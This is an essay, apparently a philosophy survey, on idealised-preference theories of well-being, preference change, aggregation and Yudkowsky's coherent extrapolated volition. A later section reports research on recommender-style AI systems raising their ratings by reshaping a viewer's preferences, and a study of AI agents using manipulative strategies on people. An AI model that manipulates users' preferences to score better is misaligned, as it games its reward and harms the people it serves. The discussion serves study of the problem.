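Anna's choice of career shows how the conflict can arise. If her desire for admiration survives Brandt's test, his verdict certainly connects with her motives, but anyone who thinks she has been pursuing the wrong thing since school will find that it corrects too little. Anna-Plus can correct much more, but her advice may not move Anna.

Railton can reply that, on his theory, a person's good need not appeal to her as she is now. Sobel explains that Railton requires only that her own desires would respond once she understood the options more accurately. Her present temperament then limits what can be good for her, while information still corrects her particular aims. This answers Loeb in cases like that of Lonnie, the traveller who soon comes to want the clear fluids his advisor would recommend. The reply is less convincing when a person would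 have to acquire a new temperament before she responded, because her good would then be connected to motives she does not yet have.

### Why correct desires at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised a problem that would remain even if a fully informed advisor were possible and had the person's complete trust. His argument can be put like this:

1. A person's desires either make things good for her or help her to detect what is good for her anyway.
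2. If they only detect it, there is a reason to correct them, but her good does not depend on her desires.
3. If they make things good, there is no independent fact for corrected desires to match more closely.
4. So someone who bases a person's good on her desires has no reason to correct them first.

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch compares this to checking a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge the battery.

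Enoch considered several replies to this objection. One is that corrected desires give more plausible verdicts about what is good for people. He thought a theory needs a further rationale, since many different theories could be built to give the same verdicts. Another reply, suggested by Lewis, is that people already correct their desires when they stop to imagine an option more fully. Enoch answered that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He exempted philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value. Sobel notes that this is a large exemption, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their accounts in roughly that spirit.

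Sobel's own reply is that the correction does have an independent fact to match, which is what the option would be like rather than how good it is. The woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart pictures a happy marriage that would never happen. In a sense, she does not want the marriage she would actually have. Accurate information gives her a desire that is more truly for its object, and someone who bases a person's good on her desires has reason to prefer such desires. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information just to get the answers they already favoured, since a common complaint about such theories is that it would be impossible to know much about what a fully informed person would want.

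Enoch also assumed that a desire theory should start from all of a person's actual desires, because only these connect her to her good. Sobel answers that people feel alienated from some of their actual desires, such as an addict's hated craving, but seldom from what they would want if they knew more.

This seems to me a good reason to correct false pictures of an option, but it doesn't justify all the corrections philosophers have proposed. It does not explain why the person must also be in Harsanyi's ideal state of mind or have a better personality. It also relies on an accurate forecast, which Sobel argued in 1994 is impossible for some lives. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Roberto Fumagalli published another defence of informed-preference theories in 2025.

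### Relying on actual desires

A theory of a person's good might avoid these problems by not correcting desires at all. Murphy's paper defends a simple desire-fulfilment theory that does not appeal to hypothetical desires. Chris Heathwood, who surveys the alternatives in *Subjective theories of well-being* (2014), also holds that actual desires are enough.

The view looks hopeless unless we separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. The man with the petrol wants the bottle only as a means to gin, which it does not contain. Even if someone wants a harmful thing for its own sake, a defender such as Heathwood can say that getting it is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because it prevents him from satisfying many other desires. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, adds that someone's disappointment with what he thought he wanted may be a sign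 that he never wanted it for its own sake.

Things that people do not yet want are harder to explain. Noggle suggests appealing to a more general desire. Dave does not want a cat, but he may well want company, which a cat would provide. Pineapple may likewise satisfy a general desire for pleasant food. For someone with no such desire, a defender can compare two possible futures. In the one with pineapple, the person comes to want it and gets it, so that life contains a satisfied desire that the other lacks.

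This reply also has a problem. If new desires count whenever they are satisfied, it seems one could improve a person's life by giving him many desires that are easy to satisfy. Noggle avoids some of these difficulties by giving special weight to the concerns central to a person's identity. But as Enoch pointed out, anyone who counts some actual desires and not others has to explain why.

An observer who accepted this view would not have to work out what an imaginary advisor would say, but she would still need to find out which things people want for their own sake and which they want only as a means to something else.

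### Starting from values instead

Others deny that desires are the starting point. James Griffin, as Shemmer describes him, holds that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable. On this view, Anna should ask what is worth wanting about each career, rather than what she would want if she knew more, and her preference should follow from the answer. Rosati later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

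In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues criticised the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. A ranking shows that someone puts honesty above comfort, but not what she means by honesty or why it matters to her. They also argued that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale, and that a rational person need not rank every pair of options.

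Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose Anna, after long thought, prefers neither career. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding £500 to the offer in mathematics. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now prefer mathematics. If she still prefers neither, although she certainly prefers mathematics with £500 to mathematics without it, then her preferences are incomplete. Assigning a single number to each option cannot represent such preferences, because for any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal.

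Some decision theorists object that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Anna might swap mathematics with £500 for philosophy, since she does not prefer what she is giving up. She might then swap philosophy for mathematics without the £500, which leaves her worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing any swap that would leave her with a worse version of it. It is disputed whether a rational person may let past options affect her choices in this way.

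If incomplete preferences are acceptable, some of the difficulties about advisors are less serious. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, we could conclude that the two lives are incomparable. The disagreement among Sobel's advisors would then accurately reflect that the person's good has no complete ranking.

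Starting from values also brings back the problem that led philosophers to start from desires. As Shemmer remarks, many attempts to explain what is good without depending on what people want have failed. Anyone who offers such an account must say whether Rawls's man is wrong to spend his life counting blades of grass, and explain how they know.

It also changes what we can infer from a record of choices. If both offers expire on Friday, Anna will have to accept one of them. If she accepts the philosophy offer, the record will show that she chose philosophy over mathematics, whether or not she ever preferred it.

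## How preferences change, and which of them count afterwards

Records are harder still to interpret when a person's choices change over time. Suppose a woman can keep her present job, which is worth 5 to her, or move to a new one, which is worth 10 if the colleagues are kind and 2 if they are not. In standard decision theory, an uncertain option is worth its expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If *p* is the chance that the colleagues are kind, then

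*EU(new job) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2*.

At first she puts the chance at 25%, so the new job is worth 4 and she refuses it. After talking to people who work there, she raises the chance to 75%. The job is now worth 8 and she accepts. She falls ill before she can start, and a year later the firm repeats its offer. This time she refuses. Two quite different histories could explain her second refusal:

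| | Chance of kindness | Value if kind | Value if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 25% | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| After her enquiries | 75% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A year later, if her values have changed | 75% | 6 | 1 | 4.75 |
| A year later, if her beliefs have changed | about 34% | 10 | 2 | 4.75 |

Her acceptance was a belief-driven change, because her enquiries changed the probability of kind colleagues while the value she placed on them stayed the same. In a taste change, the values change, as in the third row. Nobody could tell from her second refusal whether her beliefs or her values had changed. Assuring her that the colleagues were kind would not reveal which, because she would then accept the job whether it was worth 10 or 6 to her. But if she had that assurance and was also offered a third job worth 8, she would choose the new job under her old values and the third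 job under her new ones.

Information can also cause a taste change. A man who hears that his brother has died may stop wanting to go to parties, although he learned nothing new about parties. So an experimenter who gives people facts and sees their preferences change has not yet shown that the change was belief-driven.

### Models of preference change

George Stigler and Gary Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed that economists should explain behaviour without assuming that fundamental tastes change or differ between people. On their account, someone who seems to have lost her taste for the padded jackets of the 1980s still wants social distinction, which the jackets no longer provide. They explained rising heroin use in a similar way. The user wants euphoria, each dose makes future euphoria more costly to produce, and he takes more heroin because his demand for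 euphoria hardly falls as the cost rises.

If Stigler and Becker were right, we could still find a person's settled preferences when their choices change, provided we looked deep enough. The woman with the job offer might have wanted companionship all along, and kind colleagues might matter less to her now because she has made friends elsewhere. But an ingenious economist can nearly always find some underlying good that a person could have wanted throughout, so finding one is weak evidence that tastes stayed the same. With heroin, we also have direct reason to think that tastes change, since the drug acts on the brain that has the preferences.

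The philosopher Richard Bradley examined how far their thesis could go in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008). In the first model, classical conditioning, a person learns that something is true, and her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The woman might read a staff survey and revise the chance of kindness by Bayes's rule. The second is Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, in which her prior beliefs can change too. An hour in the office might leave her 75% confident that people there are kind, though she could not name a fact that convinced her. Only the third model, generalised conditioning, also lets her fundamental desires change. If *W* stands for her new values and *Q* for her new probabilities, the job's new value is

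*W(job) = W(job and kind) × Q(kind, given job) + W(job and unkind) × Q(unkind, given job)*.

With values of 6 and 1 and a 75% chance of kindness, this gives the 4.75 in the table. She can use the equation to revise her preference for the job once she values kindness less, but it does not explain why she came to value it less. Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than a mechanical result of desires plus information. If he is right, an observer who knew all of a person's desires and everything she was about to learn might still be unable to predict her decision.

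Bradley later extended the model to people who have not made up their minds. He represents such a person as a group of "avatars" with different values, and she prefers one option to another only if all of them do. When she makes up her mind, she loses the avatars that disagree with her decision. The extended model fits Williams's example of a person who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided what would count as one.

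Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objected that Bradley's Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of preference change. He compared it with a model by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a person who changes one preference adjusts the others only as much as consistency requires. Both models mainly address what else should change after an initial change.

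Attention is one possible source of the original change. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, suggest that a person forms preferences from the "motivationally salient" properties of the options, meaning the ones she focuses on. After having gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and no longer care whether it tastes rich. If *M* is the set of salient properties, she weakly prefers *x* to *y* when she ranks the set of *x*'s properties in *M* at least as high as the set of *y*'s. Dietrich and List call this underlying ranking of sets of properties her weighing relation.

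In their example, a person chooses among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then being only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. When health is salient, with or without sweetness, she prefers the healthy one. Her preference can therefore reverse without her learning anything about the cakes and without any change in the weighing relation.

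The weighing relation looks like a good candidate for a latent preference. An observer who knew a person's weighing relation could work out what she would prefer in every state of attention, but would still need to know which state gives her true preference. Perhaps it is the state in which everything relevant is salient, but this assumes that people choose best when they have everything in mind. The model leaves the explanation of salience to psychology. It also cannot represent every change in preference. If someone ranks sweetness below having no salient properties, no shift of attention will make her prefer a cake because it is sweet. Her weighing relation would have to change, and the theory treats it as stable.

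### The order of facts and experiences

The difference between beliefs and tastes bears on what Railton called a big "if", his assumption that a person would end up wanting the same things whatever order she learned the facts in. If she updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the order makes no difference to what she finally believes. Suppose the woman starts with a 25% chance of kind colleagues, or odds of 1 to 3. She then receives a warm letter, which is eighteen times as likely if they are kind, and sees someone slam a door, which is half as likely if they are kind. The letter multiplies the odds by eighteen, to 6 to 1, or about 86%, and the door halves them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If she sees the door first, the odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%, and the letter then raises them to 3 to 1. She ends at 75% either way, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. If one piece of evidence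 affects how much weight the other deserves, she has to allow for that, but the order still does not change the result.

When experiences change her values, though, their order can change her choice. Suppose she thinks her colleagues are as likely to be kind as not, so the job is worth 6 to her. A year of working alone would halve the value she puts on the job with kind colleagues, and a summer in a friendly team would add 4 to it. If the year alone comes first, that value goes from 10 to 5 and then to 9, which makes the job worth 5.5, and she accepts. If the summer comes first, it goes from 10 to 14 and then to 7, which makes the job worth 4.5, and she refuses.

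Choosing can itself change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Anna, who could take trial courses in mathematics and philosophy, might lean towards whichever she chose first. Order effects can also arise because people forget evidence or cling to first impressions, so an experimenter who finds one must check what the participants believe before concluding anything about what they value.

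If a person's tastes depend on the order in which she learns things, the question of what she would want if fully informed may have several correct answers, one for each order. Someone must then decide which of the resulting preferences should count.

### The nobleman and the fox

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints the passage in which he tells her that if he loses these ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

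Parfit thought she should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, but Parfit argued that her husband can't, because in an ethically important sense the middle-aged man is not the one she made the promise to. He held that what matters is how strongly two selves are connected, for example through shared memories and beliefs. The nobleman's case suggests that shared values count too.

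*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that Parfit's example is more complex than he thought, and that living in his world might be far harder than he allowed. If the young man has really gone, it is unclear whether his wife is still married to anybody, or whether the older man owes the younger one's debts. Parfit can reply that connection comes in degrees, so the older man may be close enough to remain her husband but too distant to cancel this promise. That reply needs a standard for how much connection is enough in each case.

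It also matters why he changed his mind. If he has learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, a new belief changed his preference, and his younger self would presumably have wanted her to listen. If he has simply grown used to comfort, that is the change his younger self foresaw and asked her to guard against.

People get used to having little, just as they get used to comfort. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. The fox acquires a false belief about the grapes, but Elster was more interested in people who stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing why. A woman whose society bars her from studying may sincerely say that she does not want to, and a survey that accurately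 recorded her answer would make the ban look harmless.

One objection is that adjusting to limits is often sensible. Sidgwick's prudent people stop longing for fine weather, and an ageing footballer does well to take up coaching. Calling someone's preference adaptive can also be a way of refusing to listen to her. Elster replied by distinguishing preferences that adapt without a person's awareness from wants she deliberately cultivates because she can satisfy them. If a woman has been barred from university, lifting the ban and seeing what she then wants would give better evidence than her answer alone. But that evidence is available only after someone has lifted the ban, and her habits might outlast it.

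### Choosing for a self that does not exist yet

Sometimes people cannot consult their later preferences when making a choice, because the choice itself will create those preferences. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices such as whether to have a first child. She argues that only becoming a parent can teach a person what it is like to be one, and that it may also change what that person cares about most. Someone without children therefore cannot assign a value to parenthood by imagining it, and without that value cannot compare the expected utilities of having a child and remaining childless.

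Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks that decision theory can handle choices that change what a person values. A person may be uncertain about her future values, just as she may be about the weather. If 30% of people who were once much like her value parenthood at 1 and the rest at 6, she can use the average, 4.5. Paul replies that a choice based on other people's reports would not be authentic, because it would not rest on the person's own grasp of what she was choosing. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. But that decision does not rest on a grasp of the new life either, so it is hard to see how it could be more authentic. Paul's point about the limits of statistics is more convincing, since the average does not show which group a person belongs to.

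Even a person who could foresee her future preferences perfectly would still need to know how to use them. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) describes someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that she should consider only how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she didn't lead. Suppose that if she married, she would value marriage at 6 and single life at 8, and if she stayed single, she would value single life at 3 and marriage at 7. Bykvist would compare the 6 with the 3 and advise her to marry, even though she would then prefer to be single.

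This gives a definite answer, provided the two selves' numbers are on a common scale, but it ignores a preference that the married woman really has. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that we risk incoherence if we hold both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for her. We could avoid this by giving up the first claim, but then the best life may be one that shrinks a person's desires until they are easily satisfied.

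Pettigrew would count all of a person's selves. He treats them as members of a group and takes a weighted average of their values. Aneri, for example, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value the job at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her later self as a police officer. She should join the police if

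*(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 > 6*,

which is true when *w* is greater than one quarter.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to a person's present values, and sometimes to past selves whose sacrifices the person now benefits from. In his version of the nobleman case, Fernando wants to bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have it. If the older Fernando's weight were fixed, he could prevail just by wanting this intensely enough. Under Pettigrew's proposal, a future self with more extreme values gets less weight, because those values are further from Fernando's present ones.

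Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to one, so it cannot settle what Fernando should do. She also argues that favouring nearby selves does not always help, using the example of Fernanda, who would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but will want to give the money to charity when she retires. Pettigrew's argument implies that she should commit now to buying the portraits. Pettigrew can say that he offered the weights favouring nearby selves as reasonable rather than rationally required, and Burri grants that his theory leaves room for giving morally better preferences more weight. But then what Fernanda should do depends partly on a moral judgement, which data about her past and future wants cannot supply.

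The later self who lives with the result of a choice is not always a good judge of it. Pettigrew illustrates this with the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she did not have a different one. So she would be glad to have become pregnant now, but this is plainly a bad reason not to wait, because her gladness would come from a bond that her choice created.

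### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Deborah's case is also a problem for anyone who justifies changing another person's wants by pointing out that the person is happy with the change. Teachers, parents and public health campaigns all change what people want, often deliberately, and few people object to all of it. But a confidence trickster also changes what his victims want, and they may be grateful to him for months, so their gratitude can't be enough to justify the change.

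The question matters in practice because designers often train AI systems to satisfy preferences that the systems can also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. In their version, the reward function represents a person's preferences, which can change over time and in response to what the system does.

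Suppose a viewer rates documentaries at 8 and short clips at 5, but would rate clips at 9 after a month of watching mostly clips. A system that aims for the highest rating at the end of the month will show her clips and raise its score by changing her preferences. Designers could prevent this by scoring everything by her original ratings, but that would also stop the system from introducing her to music that she does not care for yet and would come to love. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving changing preferences and found that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. Adjusting how far ahead a system plans may help, but only in part.

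Watching for changes of mind is not enough to detect bad influence, as *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) shows. Participants rated a good option and a harmful one before and after talking to an AI agent. In one of the study's two kinds of decision, 16.7% of those who talked to a neutral agent left their rating of the good option unchanged, compared with 11.4% of those whose agent had a set of manipulative strategies, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people in both groups changed their rating, so the direction and cause of a change matter more than whether it happened.

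*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view about people whose moral judgements shift while they give feedback to an AI. Some shifts may reflect better-formed preferences, in which case a system should give the later answers more weight. Others may be noise, which calls for methods that are robust to random error. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing what caused the shift, which a list of answers does not record.

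Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of a person's changing preferences. They want it to remain coherent and grounded in good evidence, with limits on manipulation, and they want the person to endorse it on reflection and keep her ability to act. These are sensible aims, but limiting influence requires a baseline, since the viewer's tastes would also have changed if she had spent the month with her friends. Deborah's case shows that endorsement counts for little when the influence produced it. Asking the person beforehand and telling her how the influence works would help. This test would separate most teachers from tricksters, but it would not settle Fernando's case, because he understands how he will change and objects anyway.

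*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even if an AI could predict every response its deployment would trigger, a technically correct decision would lack legitimacy if the people affected had no recognised procedure for contesting it. Likewise, even if a system correctly predicts that the viewer will come to prefer the clips, she can still object to it changing her preferences without asking her.

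## Extrapolating the wishes of a group or of humanity

The viewer can speak for herself about how a system affects her tastes, but a village has no wants apart from those of its inhabitants, who may disagree.

Suppose five villagers own a field together and must choose between planting an orchard and building a car park. All five know every relevant fact and have thought about it for as long as they like. If they all want the orchard, then in a clear sense the village wants it. But suppose three of them value the car park 1 point more than the orchard, while the other two value the orchard 4 points more than the car park. A majority vote gives the car park, by three to two. Adding up the strengths of their preferences gives the orchard, by 8 to 3. A rule that requires unanimity leaves the field as it is.

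Each of these rules has defenders, and we can't tell which is right from what the villagers want for the field. The villagers could choose a rule themselves, but they would need another rule to make that choice. Adding up the strengths of preferences also assumes that one person's 4 can be compared with another's 1, which is disputed. So anyone who claims to know what a group truly wants must show either that its members' idealised preferences agree or that there is a right way to combine them.

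### Smith's convergence claim

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that idealised preferences would agree. Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values* that Smith wanted to reconcile the belief that moral statements are objective with the belief that they move people to act. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith claims that nobody has normative reasons (considerations that justify actions) unless the desires of all fully rational people would converge, and that we can have some confidence that they would.

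A fully rational person, in Smith's sense, has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines her options adequately, and has coherent desires. The definition does not specify what she wants. If it required her to want the right things, the claim that fully rational people would agree would be true by definition, and therefore empty.

Smith allows people's tastes to differ by treating them as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar would give him a reason to visit. Sobel points out that this works only for tastes. He quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would willingly eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard wants not to be cruel, however, even in an imagined case where he would want to be. Fully rational people would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are mere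 tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as dressing fashionably whether or not one feels like it.

Sobel also warns that we can always find some agreement if we describe it vaguely enough. All five villagers may want to live a good life, but this does not settle what they should do with the field.

Smith expected more than vague agreement because he thought that people who argued carefully about ethics would give up convictions that the arguments did not support, and that their desires would change accordingly. The standard objection is that nothing guarantees they would all end up with the same desires. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* develops this objection using Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to avoid harming people outside his organisation. Smith's condition requires unanimity, so if this man is fully rational, his dissent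 alone gives us grounds to doubt that there are any moral facts.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that his argument that ideal reasoners would converge on the same desires failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each considered the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends with a utilitarian's desires and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist, who judges actions by principles that people could not reasonably reject. Smith would like to say that at least one of them reasoned from bad premises, but to identify those premises he would need to know what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish. In his earlier book he had blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either without assuming which desires ideal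 reasoners would share.

Smith has since tried to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, and he thinks we can similarly rank agents by how well they know the world and satisfy their desires in it. The hard step is showing that being good at satisfying desires requires having particular desires, since Harman's criminal may be very good at getting what he wants. Smith believes he has shown this in other papers.

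Sobel denies that reasons depend on convergence. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream has a reason to choose it, even though an equally rational person may prefer vanilla. If Sobel is right, Shinger and Shcanlon can both have good reasons for what they do. But they still have no shared idealised preference, and a society containing both would need a rule for combining what they want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

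In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a future AI far more powerful than humans should be built to do. He distrusted any list of moral principles that its programmers might write, since the principles could be wrong and nobody could correct them afterwards. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. The proposal is known as CEV.

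Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a deeper sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper want his volition. This case is as easy as the petrol case. It is harder to work out how Fred would write the code for a powerful AI if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky accepted that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

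CEV therefore needs a procedure for deriving volitions from actual people. Yudkowsky described the result as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster would help in cases such as a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

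Yudkowsky explained the third condition by imagining that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

He added that the procedure should model people as they would be if they had "grown up farther together", not as each would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. It should also leave out any desire that a person would not want counted.

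These changes may not lead to a clear answer, and Yudkowsky named three ways they can fall short. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

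Yudkowsky used "coherent" to mean that many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and that no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorise one. For example, if our incomprehensibly distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, he thought this was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he did not think it was a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

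Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay. He intended CEV only as a first step, in which humanity would be asked what should replace it, and he worried that rules requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove later. He left these rules for what counts as "coherent" in the text but said that the first version of the procedure might not include them.

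### Where wishes diverge

When people's volitions are unpredictable because humanity has not yet made some decision, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should shut down safely or ask a programmer rather than guess. He accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described the AI as acting only to the extent that most extrapolated people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings.

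Yudkowsky had reasons to expect more agreement than this. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also argued that hatreds cancel out because each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But people who wish everyone well can still disagree about what that requires. Singer and Scanlon, for example, may both be kind, and neither is obviously making a mistake that more information would correct.

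If the first attempt failed to produce coherence, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try other plausible definitions of what humanity wants, provided they tried only a few and looked only for coherence. He set these limits because someone who kept changing the definition until she liked the answer would be imposing her own wishes.

He acknowledged several unsolved problems. He called his definitions of spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and did not know whether different starting definitions would lead to the same result. He saw a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone and would probably get some of the rights wrong. He considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but a judge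 from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it out of disgust at interracial marriage. He also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person.

An alternative is to extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give each person what they would want. Yudkowsky thought humanity might eventually choose this, but did not want to start with it. Someone would have to decide in advance who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and people could not collectively revise those decisions afterwards. He also noted that the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old baby might not include growing up into an ordinary human being.

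### What must already be in people

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether CEV would treat the volitions of current and past humans as a data set and extend the trends. He replied that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. The model should predict what would happen if someone gave the person new knowledge, had her think for a year, and asked for her opinion after fifty years of growing up. Fred's case shows why Yudkowsky wanted so much detail. A record of what Fred said and did might include his stated reason for killing Steve but nothing about his hatred or his hope of losing it.

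Yudkowsky suggested that for a modest purpose, such as emergency help to civilisation, it could be enough to predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, even if no individual's answer were predictable. He also suggested that guesses based on very rough models and little information might get some things right, but offered no evidence that they would.

CEV depends on people having dispositions that, together with the facts and a chosen procedure, determine their extrapolated preferences closely enough to act on. People don't need to have those preferences already. Yudkowsky assumed less about decisions that humanity has yet to make, since he told the AI to wait for humanity to make them.

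He also did not think that knowing someone's volition gives others the right to act on it. He held that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere for others' good. He made an exception for CEV because he thought an AI would need different precautions, but he denied that CEV's conclusions would have moral authority and said he would not be obliged to change his mind to match them.

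### A parliament of possible selves

crazy88 and a co-author call the extrapolated wishes of one person her personal CEV, and suggest that finding humanity's might require at least partly finding each person's first. Personal CEV closely resembles the ideal advisor theories, so it may inherit their problems. Their answer is that personal CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for a person, not to define it, so it need not be perfect.

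Their parliament of a person's possible selves is one such method. They claim that it avoids three of Sobel's four objections, and add that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted.

The parliament still needs rules for making decisions, so the villagers' difficulties recur within one person. Suppose that seven of Anna's ten possible selves vote for philosophy and three for mathematics. Philosophy wins under majority rule, while mathematics has a 30% chance under a lottery weighted by votes. If the members may trade, the three might concede the career in exchange for choosing where Anna lives.

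A commenter on the post defends CEV as an attempt to describe a good outcome precisely enough for a computer to approximate it. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach he thinks is water, the AI could take a model of how he decides, replace his beliefs with accurate ones, and run the model again. The commenter admits that extracting coherent wishes from a realistic model of a human would be much harder.

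The bleach example works because the man wants water whichever reasonable method we use. The defence of personal CEV as a way of finding out what someone wants also depends on the person already having a preference to find. If Anna has no settled preference between the careers, the voting rule helps to create one rather than imperfectly estimating one she already has.

### Choosing the procedure

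People have desires, habits and convictions, many of which conflict. If a person's true values are whatever an idealising procedure produces from these, we cannot test the procedure by asking whether it preserved her values. Choosing a procedure would be easier if people's basic values were stored in some readable form, because we could then give a person more information and check that her values had stayed the same.

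Suppose a woman could spend ten years reflecting either alone or with friends, and would learn the same facts either way. Alone, she would come to value solitude and scholarship above everything, whereas with friends she would come to value family life. Each later self would think that her own way of reflecting was the better one. It is hard to see what further fact could show which of them represents what the woman truly wants.

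Both have full information, so it cannot be the basis for choosing between them. We could ask which way of reflecting she prefers now, but she may be undecided, or her present preference may be a mistake that reflection would correct. We could ask which she would prefer after ideal reflection, but then we need to know which kind of reflection is ideal. Her approval of a procedure after going through it is not enough either, because successful brainwashing could also produce approval.

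Yudkowsky's padded cell raises the same problem. He preferred to model people growing up together, partly because people do influence one another and partly because social forces contribute to "niceness". The second reason is a value judgement, which he made before the extrapolation began. He recognised this more generally, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

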